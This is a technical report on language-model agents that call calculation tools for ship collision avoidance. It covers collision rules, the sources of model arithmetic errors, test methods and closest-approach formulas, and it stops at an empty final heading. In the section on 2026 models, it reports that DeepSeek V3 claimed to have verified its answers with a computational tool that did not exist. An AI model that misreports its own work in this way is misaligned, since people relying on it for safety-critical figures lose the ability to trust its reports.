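# Language model agents that use calculation tools for safety-critical decisions

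## What these agents do and where a wrong number matters

Language model agents that use calculation tools are AI systems in which a text-producing program makes some of the judgements in a task and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Researchers build them for decisions that depend on a number and in which a mistake can kill people, such as when a ship must turn, how far apart two aircraft should stay, or how much of a drug a patient should get. Collision avoidance between ships shows clearly how the two parts divide the work, because the geometry is simple and the rules are public.

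*Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a ship-advice system of the same name. Its training data include a case in which two ships meet in coastal water. Own ship, the vessel the system advises, is heading almost due west at 4.2 knots. The target ship, which it may have to avoid, is 2,725.6 metres away, nearly dead ahead, and heading almost due east at 5.2 knots.

An officer on the bridge must make four judgements. First, she identifies which ship is the threat, where it is and which way it points. Second, she works out how near the two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed (the distance at the closest point of approach, or DCPA) and how long until that happens (the time to the closest point of approach, or TCPA). Third, she finds the rule that applies. Fourth, she chooses a manoeuvre, which means deciding what heading to take and when. The recommended manoeuvre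 in this case is a right turn to 294 degrees, about 24 degrees off the old course.

Navies already separate these steps in a standard form, the Captain's Report, which lists the target's position and motion, then the closest-approach figures and the collision risk, then the rule, then the action. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (Dutta and Louis, 2026) describes a training simulator that uses this form and was tested on 30 students. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes only three steps: assessing the situation, deciding on the rule, and acting. It includes the arithmetic in "assessing the situation", where it is easy to overlook, which is a good reason to list it separately.

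People often get these judgements wrong. Zhang and colleagues report estimates that human error causes 89–96% of collisions, while Ma and colleagues attribute 75% to wrong decisions by crews. The gap suggests that such figures are loosely defined, and neither includes the collisions that crews prevented.

The arithmetic can also go wrong without anyone noticing. The training example gives a DCPA of 0.1 nautical miles and a TCPA of 11.1 minutes. The distance fits the other figures, but the time doesn't, because two ships closing at 9.4 knots cover 2,725.6 metres (1.47 nautical miles) in about 9.4 minutes. The readings may have come from slightly different moments. The sentence reads well with either time, and its advice to turn to starboard (the right) is correct at nine minutes or at eleven.

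The error can cause harm once a program acts on the number. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simple avoidance system that treats a target as a threat only if four conditions hold: the closest approach is still to come, it falls within a set look-ahead time, the DCPA is below a set radius, and the distance between the ships is shrinking. With a ten-minute look-ahead and a suitable radius, the system raises the alarm if the closest approach is calculated to be 9.4 minutes away, but not if it is calculated to be 11.1 minutes away.

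This report is about decisions like that one. The decision is numerical because it depends on which side of a threshold a computed quantity falls, so a small error near the threshold changes what the ship does. It is safety-critical because there is little time to notice the error and nobody can undo the harm. However, a correct figure does not guarantee a good decision. *Staying on Spec* (2026) reports that the maritime literature most often uses time to closest point of approach (TCPA) or a similar measure, together with relative position, for monitoring, yet the TCPA monitor triggered inconsistently in the paper's own head-on encounters.

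### Language models, agents and tools

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a longer word or a few digits. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of security risks in tool software, points out that these models' abilities emerge from training rather than from explicit programming. This is also true of arithmetic, and a model produces the digits of a TCPA by the same process as the words around them. It can write out its working and often gets the sum right, but the process doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

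An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can take actions and see their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that also plan towards goals and work "with little to no human oversight". Many ship systems would not meet the oversight condition, because an officer approves what they recommend, but they still have the problems that come with running a model in such a loop.

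A tool is a program outside the model that the agent can call with inputs to get a result. In the robot-navigation system of *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), the tools are Python functions, each with a declared input format. The model writes the function's name and input values, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result as text. For a ship, the tool might be a collision-risk estimator, which takes positions and velocities and returns a measure of how likely or how close a collision is. The estimator does the calculation, but the model still has to call it, supply the right inputs and read the answer correctly.

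### The collision regulations

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) determine which ship gives way and how. Seven of the rules matter most for collision avoidance. The wording in the right-hand column comes from NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), the US ocean agency's edition for mariners.

| Rule | What it requires | Wording that leaves room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
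| 7, risk of collision | Use all available means to find out whether a risk exists. If in doubt, assume that it does. A steady compass bearing to an approaching ship means risk. | "appreciably change", "scanty information" |
| 8, action to avoid collision | Act positively and in good time, with a change large enough for the other ship to notice. Avoid a string of small changes. | "ample time", "safe distance", "good seamanship" |
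| 13, overtaking | The overtaking ship keeps clear. A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (straight out to the side). | "any doubt" |
| 14, head-on | Two power-driven ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard. | "nearly reciprocal" |
| 15, crossing | The power-driven ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids passing ahead. | "if the circumstances of the case admit" |
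| 16, give-way ship | The ship that must keep clear acts early and decisively. | "early and substantial", "well clear" |
| 17, stand-on ship | The other ship keeps its course and speed, at first. | "as soon as it becomes apparent" |

Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship must at first hold its course. It may manoeuvre once the give-way ship is plainly failing to act, and must do so once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. A system that turns too soon breaks the rule and confuses the other ship's crew, and turning too late can cause a collision. Rule 2(b) also allows a departure from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

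*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) stresses that the rules also deal with ships in pairs. When three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn promptly for the third.

Programmers have struggled with the COLREGs for decades, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, still lists interpreting the rules and turning them into algorithms among the open challenges. The rules' vagueness draws researchers to language models. In *CORALL*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem single out "safe distance", "good seamanship", "in doubt", "look-out" and "ample time" as phrases whose meaning varies with the vessel and the conditions. They argue that a program that has learned from human writing might interpret these phrases in context, which fixed code cannot do.

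This argument has some merit, but it can be taken too far. Rule 13 says that a ship coming up from beyond the 22.5-degree boundary "shall be deemed to be overtaking", and that a ship in any doubt must assume that it is. This is firmer than the reading by Agyei and colleagues, who treat the boundary as guidance rather than a rigid threshold. Designers who use a language model also still have to choose numbers. The risk score in *CORALL* depends on limits that its designers set, including 0.2 and 0.5 nautical miles for the DCPA and one and four minutes for the TCPA. In setting them, the designers decided much of what "safe distance" and "ample time" mean before the model receives any input.

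### Four designs

Four designs recur in this work, and they differ mainly in where the arithmetic happens and what applies the rules.

The simplest design uses a language model alone. The model receives the ships' positions, courses and speeds as text, does any calculation itself and recommends a manoeuvre. It can also take in rules, weather reports and radio messages as text, and explain its answer in words that an officer can check. But it generates the distance at closest point of approach (DCPA), the applicable rule and the manoeuvre in one stream of text, so an early numerical error carries through to the recommendation.

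The second design lets the model call tools. In Navigation-GPT, a large language model breaks the task into steps and can call five tools, which fetch sensor data, calculate DCPA and TCPA, classify the encounter, assess the risk and propose a manoeuvre. This design is meant to combine the model's breadth with exact figures, and to let the model call whichever tools the situation needs. However, the tools that classify the encounter and propose the manoeuvre rely on a smaller language model, not a calculator. Ma and colleagues trained that model on navigation examples.

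In *CORALL*, conventional programs compute the DCPA, TCPA, range, bearing and risk score for every target ship and put them into the model's instructions, so the model does not choose whether to call a tool. About once a second the model replies with a rule number, an action (turn to starboard, turn to port or stand on) and a short explanation, and a conventional steering system converts the action into a heading. The model cannot skip the calculation or enter the wrong ship's speed, but it also cannot request anything the designers did not foresee. Both this design and the tool-calling one are hybrids, in which a language model makes some judgements and conventional programs do the calculations.

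The last system is the conventional planner, which uses no language model. It is fast and repeatable, and an engineer can trace why it made a turn. It is also less limited than advocates of language models sometimes imply. The planner in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* extends the COLREGs' pairwise rules to any number of vessels, one of the jobs researchers have wanted language models to do.

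Ma and colleagues propose putting a language model on a ship to handle inputs that nobody planned for. They concede that ordinary programs can handle the standard encounters, perhaps more efficiently. But they argue that code written for a fixed set of conditions may behave unpredictably outside them, and that such conditions are common at sea. For example, a large area of fishing nets might suddenly appear to starboard, just where the ship should turn under the COLREGs.

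Comparing a hybrid with the language model alone can show only that the calculation tool helps. To show that the language model helps, an experiment has to compare the hybrid with a good conventional planner, on awkward cases as well as standard ones.

### What robustness means

Researchers often describe these systems as robust. A robust system produces fewer unsafe outcomes across varied, unexpected and faulty inputs. Varied inputs differ in the angles, speeds and number of ships. Unexpected ones include fishing nets, or a give-way ship that fails to give way. Faulty ones include a dead sensor, a tool that never returns a result, or a speed in metres per second where the program requires knots.

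A system with a better average score can still be less robust. Suppose systems A and B each face 1,000 encounters, some with strange traffic or broken sensors. System A picks the manoeuvre an expert would pick in 980, but five of its 20 mistakes end in a collision. System B matches the expert in only 950, but all 50 of its mistakes are detours that endanger no one. Although A has the better average, B is more robust and the better choice for a ship's bridge. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes the same pattern among AI agents generally, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

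Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a related but narrower measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run an agent on a set of tasks, then run it again with tool failures, rearranged data or reworded instructions, and divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. This measures whether performance holds up under those changes. But an agent that succeeds half the time in both conditions scores a perfect 1, so a high score doesn't show that a ship's crew could rely on the agent.

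They measure the severity of failures separately, as safety, and leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Neither benchmark involved ships, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be safer.

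The count of unsafe outcomes has to include near misses and dangerous breaches of the rules as well as collisions, and it has to cover the whole encounter, not just the moment of passing. A ship that turned away from every other ship might seldom hit anything, but it would repeatedly break Rule 17, and other crews would have to guess what it would do next.

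## Finding out what the model miscalculates

Anyone who plans to give a language model a calculation tool should first find out which calculations the model gets wrong without one, and why. The cause matters as much as the error rate because a calculator prevents dropped carries, but if the model mistakes knots for metres per second, it will still give the calculator the wrong speed.

### Where the errors come from

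Errors can begin before the model calculates anything, because the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, doesn't cut numbers by place value. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition, describes how GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any left over into a shorter token at the end. A range of 2725 metres therefore becomes "272" and "5", while 12725 metres becomes "127" and "25". The first token counts tens of metres in one case and hundreds in the other, and the model has to infer which from the tokens that follow.

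Decimals cause a similar problem. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of how these systems handle basic numbers, discusses a well-known error in which models rank 9.11 above 9.9. Ni attributes this to the model comparing the token "11" with the token "9". An agent on a ship's bridge would make the equivalent mistake if it treated a DCPA of 0.45 nautical miles as above a minimum of 0.5.

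Tokens only partly explain these errors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used probes, which are small programs that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. Across six open models, the probes mostly recovered the numbers in ordinary sentences with over 90% accuracy, which suggests that models do not treat numbers only as text. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. When a model gave the wrong count, a probe could still recover the right one 85–96% of the time. At least in counting, the model often represents the correct number internally but fails to output it.

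Another difficulty is that a model writes a number from left to right, while carries run from right to left. The sum of 4,738 and 5,261 is 9,999, and adding one more makes it 10,000, so even the first digit depends on what happens in the last column. A pupil working on paper can start at that column, but a model that answers at once has to work out the carries before it writes any digit.

Models can add more accurately when they write out their working first. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, on sums of two, four and six digits at successive stages of its training. After the last stage, written working raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the sums that the model finished both with and without it. The earlier stages showed no statistically significant gain. Probes could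 detect the carries inside the model both early and late in this training. However, when Dalton swapped in internal activity from a sum with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the answer that the changed carry should have given. The swapping method may be at fault, but the result is also consistent with the model not adding the way schools teach.

Training rewards the right next token whatever method produces it, so a model can learn a collection of shortcuts instead of an algorithm. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama models in which several separate mechanisms, each flawed, pushed the output towards the right sum. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found what looks like a similar pattern in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems and required immediate answers. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 56.4% right, and problems with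 more carries were harder. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Perhaps the model estimates the product's size and some properties of its digits separately, although the odd-even pattern was weaker or absent in the other four models.

Errors like these are hard to spot by eye. An officer would notice a DCPA ten times too large but not one that is off by 1%, and an error of 1% can change the decision when the DCPA is near a threshold.

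*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) reports lower accuracy on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction across the models it compares, and calculating a TCPA requires all four. Ni adds that models often drop the minus sign when they subtract a larger number from a smaller one. A negative TCPA means the closest approach has already happened, so dropping the minus sign can make a ship that has passed look like a threat.

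### A test on long addition

Bie and colleagues used addition because the right answer is beyond dispute and mistakes are easy to classify. They generated 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all, and told each model to write only the answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which lets the model write and run short programs. They marked leniently, counting a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

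Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. However, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the result is 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen with a random answer only about 0.002% of the time. In a failed close carry, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, it might begin the answer to 10 + 19 with a 3.

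Together these explain 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma. Claude Opus 4.1's errors were mostly failed carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers.

The misalignments seem to come from the tokenizer. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is when its tokenizer leaves no short token at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 appear to use similar three-digit tokens, and when they misaligned two numbers, they were most often off by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, were usually off by one place.

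The carry errors follow a simpler pattern. If a sum contains *n* close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and 15 close carries, that chance is 86%. To test the formula, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 close carries, set *p* to match each model's error rate, and checked where in the number the first error occurred. The formula often fit closely, and it fit Gemma best. Several models erred less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

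When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy held up far better. The remaining errors came from sums where it ran no code or miscopied the result.

### Why navigation is different

*AI-rithmetic* exaggerates the danger from carries in navigation, where nobody adds 75-digit numbers. A range in metres has four or five digits and a course has three. Only about one column in five produces a close carry, so a typical navigation sum contains fewer than one. In long addition, an error in the last digit also matters as much as one in the first, whereas a navigator can ignore the last digit of a range. The paper also leaves out the parts of a navigation calculation that are more likely to go wrong.

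One of these is trigonometry. At the range in the Navigation-GPT training example, 2,725.6 metres, a one-degree error in the direction of relative motion shifts the DCPA by about 48 metres. A four-degree error shifts it by about 190 metres, more than the stated DCPA of 185 metres.

Unit errors can do more damage. A model that reads the same ships' closing speed of 9.4 knots as 9.4 metres per second gets a TCPA of 4.8 minutes, about half the true figure, even if its arithmetic is correct.

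Reference frame errors are worse, because they can leave some of the results correct. Navigators measure angles clockwise from north, while mathematics textbooks measure them anticlockwise from east. If a model applies the textbook formulas to a course of 294 degrees (roughly west-northwest), it treats the ship as heading 156 degrees (roughly south-southeast). If it makes this mistake with the courses but not the positions, the DCPA is meaningless. If it makes the mistake with both, it produces a mirror image of the situation. The DCPA and TCPA are still correct, because mirroring doesn't change distances or times, but a ship to starboard appears to port. In a crossing, a system that relied on this picture could hold its course when Rule 15 requires it to keep clear.

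Then there is the number of steps. For one target, the calculation takes roughly twelve:

- resolving each ship's speed into an eastward and a northward part (four steps)
- doing the same for the target's position (two)
- subtracting one velocity from the other (two)
- computing the square of the relative speed, the product of relative position and relative velocity, the TCPA and the DCPA (four)

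If each step is right 99.5% of the time and the steps fail independently, the 12-step calculation for one target is right 0.995^12 = 94% of the time, so about one in 17 is wrong. Five targets take 52 steps if the model works out own ship's velocity only once, and the chance that every step is right falls to 77%. To get 99.9% of single-target calculations right, the model would need to get each step right 99.992% of the time.

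This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that every wrong step makes the final answer wrong, although a model that writes out its working sometimes notices a slip and corrects it. It also assumes that errors are random. The addition results support that for carries, but a model that misunderstands a convention for units or compass angles may make the same mistake in every encounter, and then the error rate is closer to 100% than to 6%.

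### Physics questions about driving

*AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) is closer to the navigation task. It tested 50 models on multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. The physics questions require calculations such as a stopping distance or a time to collision. GPT-5 Chat got 50% of them right, and the best model, Qwen3 235B, got 67.5%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5 Chat also scored 100% on questions about traffic rules and safe driving policy. Errors in calculation could explain the gap, but the scores alone don't establish that.

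The evidence for this is weaker than the reported sample size suggests. The results table lists 2,000 questions, or 400 for each of the five question styles. But every model's score in every style is a multiple of 2.5 points, as it would be with 40 questions per style. With 400, scores could differ by as little as 0.25 points. GPT-5 Chat therefore seems to have answered 20 of 40 physics questions correctly, and Qwen3 27 of 40. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 65% for GPT-5 Chat and about 52% to 80% for Qwen3, so even the ranking of the two models is uncertain.

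The bigger problem is that Ferrag and colleagues limited each reply to 16 tokens, which is enough to give a letter but not to work out the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on physics. Someone guessing at random would have about one chance in 100,000 of getting all 40 questions wrong, so its replies were probably cut off before they reached an answer. Language models also wrote the questions and the answer key, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. The test suggests that models of 2025 couldn't reliably pick the right stopping distance without working it out, but it is poor evidence about a model that has room to calculate.

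### How the models of 2026 compare

Ni tested newer models on Number Cookbook, a set of basic tasks such as arithmetic, comparison and rounding on whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni ran Gemini 3 at two settings for how much it reasons before answering. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Numbers of familiar length | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
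| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Extended reasoning improved accuracy a lot on long numbers but slightly reduced it on numbers of familiar length, such as those used in navigation. It also used 21 times as many tokens, over 6,000 per question, which would hardly be practical for *CORALL*, the ship system that queries its model about once a second. However, the test questions are mostly single operations. Calculating a DCPA takes a dozen, and a model that can't write out its working must do them all before it produces the first digit, so extended reasoning may not cause the same small loss there.

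Results for extended reasoning are mixed in other tests too. In *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad physics problems, four of the six best models were reasoning models, but Claude Opus 4.6 in its default mode beat five of the six reasoning models tested.

The best models have improved quickly at plain arithmetic. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is a developer's informal test of seven multiplications, each asked five times, ranging from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest one, and DeepSeek V3 claimed to have checked its results with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 correctly. Seven problems are too few to establish a low error rate, but nine-digit multiplication is far harder than anything in a DCPA.

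Smaller and cheaper models are less dependable. GPT-5.4 Mini got 30 of 35 right, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10. This matters for ships because a designer may want a smaller model that can run on board without a data link. Navigation-GPT already uses a smaller model for some of its tools.

In physics, the strongest models now seldom get the theory wrong. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an average of 98.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 on problems in quantum field theory, against 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages are consistent with a set of 75 problems, of which the newer model would have missed one and the older model 11. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. Stronger models sometimes made calculation errors, but they also gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one requested, or calculated a different quantity from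 the one asked for.

*PhysMent* (2026) is more relevant to tool use because it let models run experiments in a physics simulator. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much better at comparing objects than at calculating quantities. Although the simulator did part of the arithmetic, the models commonly used the wrong formula, took the wrong value from the simulator, confused one object with another, or submitted an intermediate result as the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when allowed more attempts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse.

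*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar balance of errors in mathematical problem solving, with 61 wrong numerical calculations, 185 misunderstandings of the problem and 230 errors of logic. In 53 cases, the model ignored a condition stated in the problem.

Dropped carries are a minor worry in a ship system built on one of the strongest models of late 2026, provided the model has room to write out its working. Such a system is more likely to calculate correctly but use the wrong ship's speed. Both errors remain serious concerns with a small model or one that has to answer instantly.

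### Which remedies are available

Ni reviews the main ways to make models better with numbers and sorts them by whether they work on already trained models.

| Remedy | How it works | Usable on a trained model? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit or fixed-length tokens | Cuts every number in a consistent way | No | Makes numbers longer to process |
| xVal | Uses one token for all numbers and scales it by the value | No | Unsuitable where exact digits matter |
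| Reversed digits | Trains the model to write the last digit first | No | Addition only |
| Abacus embeddings | Labels each digit with its place in the number | No | Needs training from scratch |
| Fine-tuning on artificial examples | Gives the model extra practice | Yes | Unreliable beyond the range of the examples |
| Rewards for each correct step | Trains on the working as well as the answer | Yes | Needs data with every step marked |
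| Written reasoning | Gives the model room for intermediate results | Yes | Slow, and can add errors to easy tasks |
| Several attempts and a vote | Takes the most common answer | Yes | Multiplies the computing cost |
| Calculation tool | Hands the arithmetic to a conventional program | Yes | The model must still set up the problem |

Some of the remedies that fail on trained models work very well on new ones. With Abacus embeddings and a modified architecture, models trained on 20-digit arithmetic could handle 100 digits. But the tokenizer and the representation of digits have to be chosen before training, because everything the model learns depends on them. Ni estimates that adding xVal to an existing model would cost about as much as training it again. A ship-system designer who rents a model from an AI company can't make such changes anyway.

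Single-digit tokens are also less certain to solve the problem than Ni suggests. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, the models with single-digit tokenizers made more misalignment errors overall than those with three-digit ones.

Voting across repeated answers removes random slips, but a model that always uses the wrong compass convention will give the same wrong answer every time. For engineering, finance and medicine, Ni recommends having the model write code or an equation that a separate program runs. The program computes the equation exactly, but the model still has to find the right quantities, keep track of their units and choose the right equation. With a ready-made collision-risk estimator, the model doesn't have to choose the equation either, because the designers fix it in advance.

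### Measuring the error rate before deployment

General test scores don't show how well a model will do on a particular calculation. In Ni's tests, Gemini 3 with minimal thinking led on isolated number tasks at familiar lengths, but it scored 26.4% on school word problems with altered numbers, while GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%. On questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%. A designer has to test the model on the calculation the ship will need, and can do so in a few days.

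1. Specify the calculation exactly. List the inputs with the units, decimal places and layout in which the ship's sensors will deliver them. Decide on a tolerance before seeing any results, for example 0.05 nautical miles for the DCPA and 30 seconds for the TCPA.
2. Write a reference program, and check it against cases worked by hand and against a second program that somebody else has written. Ordinary software makes mistakes too. The expected answer to the hardest problem in *LLM Mental Math* was wrong at first, because JavaScript had rounded it.
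3. Generate the test cases. Draw most of them from realistic traffic and add a separate set of awkward ones: a DCPA just inside or just outside the limit, courses on either side of north (359 and 001 degrees are two degrees apart), nearly equal courses and speeds, ships that have already passed, and several targets at once. Include some figures that the calculation doesn't need, since irrelevant numbers have cut the performance of some models by up to 65%, according to a study that Ni reviews.
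4. Run the same model version, instructions and reasoning setting that the ship will use, with enough room for the working. Run each case several times, because the same input can produce different answers.
5. Count separately the answers outside the tolerance, the answers on the wrong side of the decision limit, and the replies with no usable answer. Then go through the wrong answers and record the cause of each: a misread input, a wrong unit or reference frame, a wrong formula, an arithmetic slip, or the right figure for the wrong ship.
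6. Use enough cases. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Forty clean cases rule out only error rates above about 7%, and it takes about 3,000 to get down to 0.1%. Repeated runs of one case don't count as new cases.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the data format changes.

The design should depend on the causes recorded in step 5. If most of the errors are arithmetic slips or wrong formulas, an estimator will remove them. If the model misreads its inputs, it will pass the same wrong values to any estimator it calls, so feeding the estimator directly from the ship's sensors is safer.

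## Computing the risk of collision

The simplest collision-risk estimator returns only the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA). Ships' radars already calculate both, and the International Maritime Organization's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment* requires sets installed since July 2008 to display them for any tracked target the officer selects. A language model that calls such an estimator gets numbers an officer could read off the radar, with the same limitations.

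### Distance and time at the closest approach

Put own ship at the centre of a chart. Let *r* be the target's position as seen from own ship, and let *v* be the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. Each has an eastward and a northward part. If neither ship changes course or speed, the target will be at *r* + *tv* after time *t*, and the square of the distance between the ships will be

|*r*|² + 2*t*(*r*·*v*) + *t*²|*v*|²

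Here *r*·*v* is the product of the two eastward parts plus the product of the two northward parts. Plotted against time, the expression is a parabola with a single lowest point, where its slope, 2(*r*·*v*) + 2*t*|*v*|², equals zero. Solving for *t* gives the time, and putting that time back into *r* + *tv* gives the distance:

TCPA = −(*r*·*v*) / |*v*|²

DCPA = |*r* + TCPA × *v*|

*Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that a program needs to handle specially. If the ships have identical velocities, the formula divides by zero. The distance between them never changes, so the program should return the present range as the DCPA and, by convention, zero as the TCPA. If the TCPA is negative, the smallest distance still to come is the present range, not the DCPA.

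The formulas also explain the seaman's rule about steady bearings. When *r* and *v* point in exactly opposite directions, the DCPA is zero and the target's compass bearing stays the same until the collision.

### Checking the head-on example

The training example from Navigation-GPT includes every input to the formulas. Own ship is heading 269.6 degrees at 4.2 knots. The target is 2,725.6 metres away, heading 87.6 degrees at 5.2 knots. The target's bearing of 355.4 degrees is relative to own ship's bow, so its compass bearing is 269.6 + 355.4 − 360 = 265.0 degrees.

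| | East | North |
|---|---|---|
| Target's position from own ship, *r* (metres) | −2,715.2 | −237.6 |
| Own ship's velocity (metres per second) | −2.161 | −0.015 |
| Target's velocity (metres per second) | 2.673 | 0.112 |
| Relative velocity, *v* (metres per second) | 4.833 | 0.127 |

From these, *r*·*v* is about −13,154 and |*v*|² is about 23.38, so the TCPA is 563 seconds, or 9.4 minutes. At that moment the target is 4 metres east and 166 metres south of own ship, so the DCPA is 166 metres, or 0.09 nautical miles. Own ship is heading west, so the target passes down its port side. The bearing at first changes by only about 0.4 degrees a minute, so an officer watching the compass would notice very little until the ships get close.

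The 11.1 minutes that Ma and colleagues report is therefore 18% too long. Rounding in the printed speeds can't explain the error, because it would still leave the TCPA between about 9.3 and 9.5 minutes.

Anyone can catch this kind of error without redoing the whole calculation. The present range, the DCPA and the distance the target still has to travel relative to own ship form a right-angled triangle, so

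range² = DCPA² + (relative speed × TCPA)²

The right-hand side gives a range of about 3,225 metres for the printed TCPA and DCPA (0.1 nautical miles), 500 metres more than the range printed in the same sentence as those values.

Another encounter in the paper has a different fault. The TCPA is roughly right, but the DCPA is about half what it should be. Own ship is on a course of 8.4 degrees and the target on 90 degrees, both at 8 knots, with the target 1,216 metres away at a relative bearing of 290.3 degrees. The paper gives a DCPA of 0.121 nautical miles and a TCPA of 3.7 minutes, while the formulas give about 0.23 nautical miles and 3.5 minutes.

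The paper doesn't show whether the calculation tool caused either error. Experienced captains had validated the decisions in the training data, but the wrong time still got through. Whatever the cause, the estimator's output needs to be tested separately from the advice based on it.

### What the two numbers leave out

The formulas assume constant course and speed, so a small turn can make a correct answer useless. If the target in the head-on example immediately turned six degrees to port, the DCPA would fall from 166 metres to almost zero, while an immediate ten-degree turn to starboard would raise it to about 430 metres.

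One reason to read the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) together with the time to that point (TCPA) is that a small change of course can greatly alter the DCPA when the TCPA is long. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a warning system that flagged a pair of ships because their DCPA was 226 metres, although their TCPA was 101.6 minutes. A ship making 10 knots covers about 17 nautical miles in that time, and a one-degree difference in its course would move it about 550 metres sideways, so the warning is almost no help in predicting how the ships will pass.

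A test for collision risk should also check that the TCPA is positive, because a negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. Dietrich and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of position and velocity, within set error limits, for each of five kinds of encounter. For ships on parallel courses, testing the DCPA alone flagged 42.8% of the combinations, and also requiring a positive TCPA cut this to 21.2%. The extra condition changed nothing in the crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, so a programmer who tested only those would not notice that it was missing.

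A time limit on the TCPA can also miss a threat, because ships enter the safety distance before their closest approach. In the head-on example, they come within half a nautical mile of each other after 6.2 minutes, about three minutes before the closest approach. When one ship overtakes another at a relative speed of one knot, the gap can be half an hour. An estimator avoids this problem if it also returns the time at which the target enters the safety distance.

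Dietrich and colleagues show that, when a calculation allows for sensor error, the smallest possible DCPA and the smallest possible TCPA may come from different positions and velocities. Designers who compute the two minimums separately may therefore get values that can't occur in the same encounter.

### Measures for other situations

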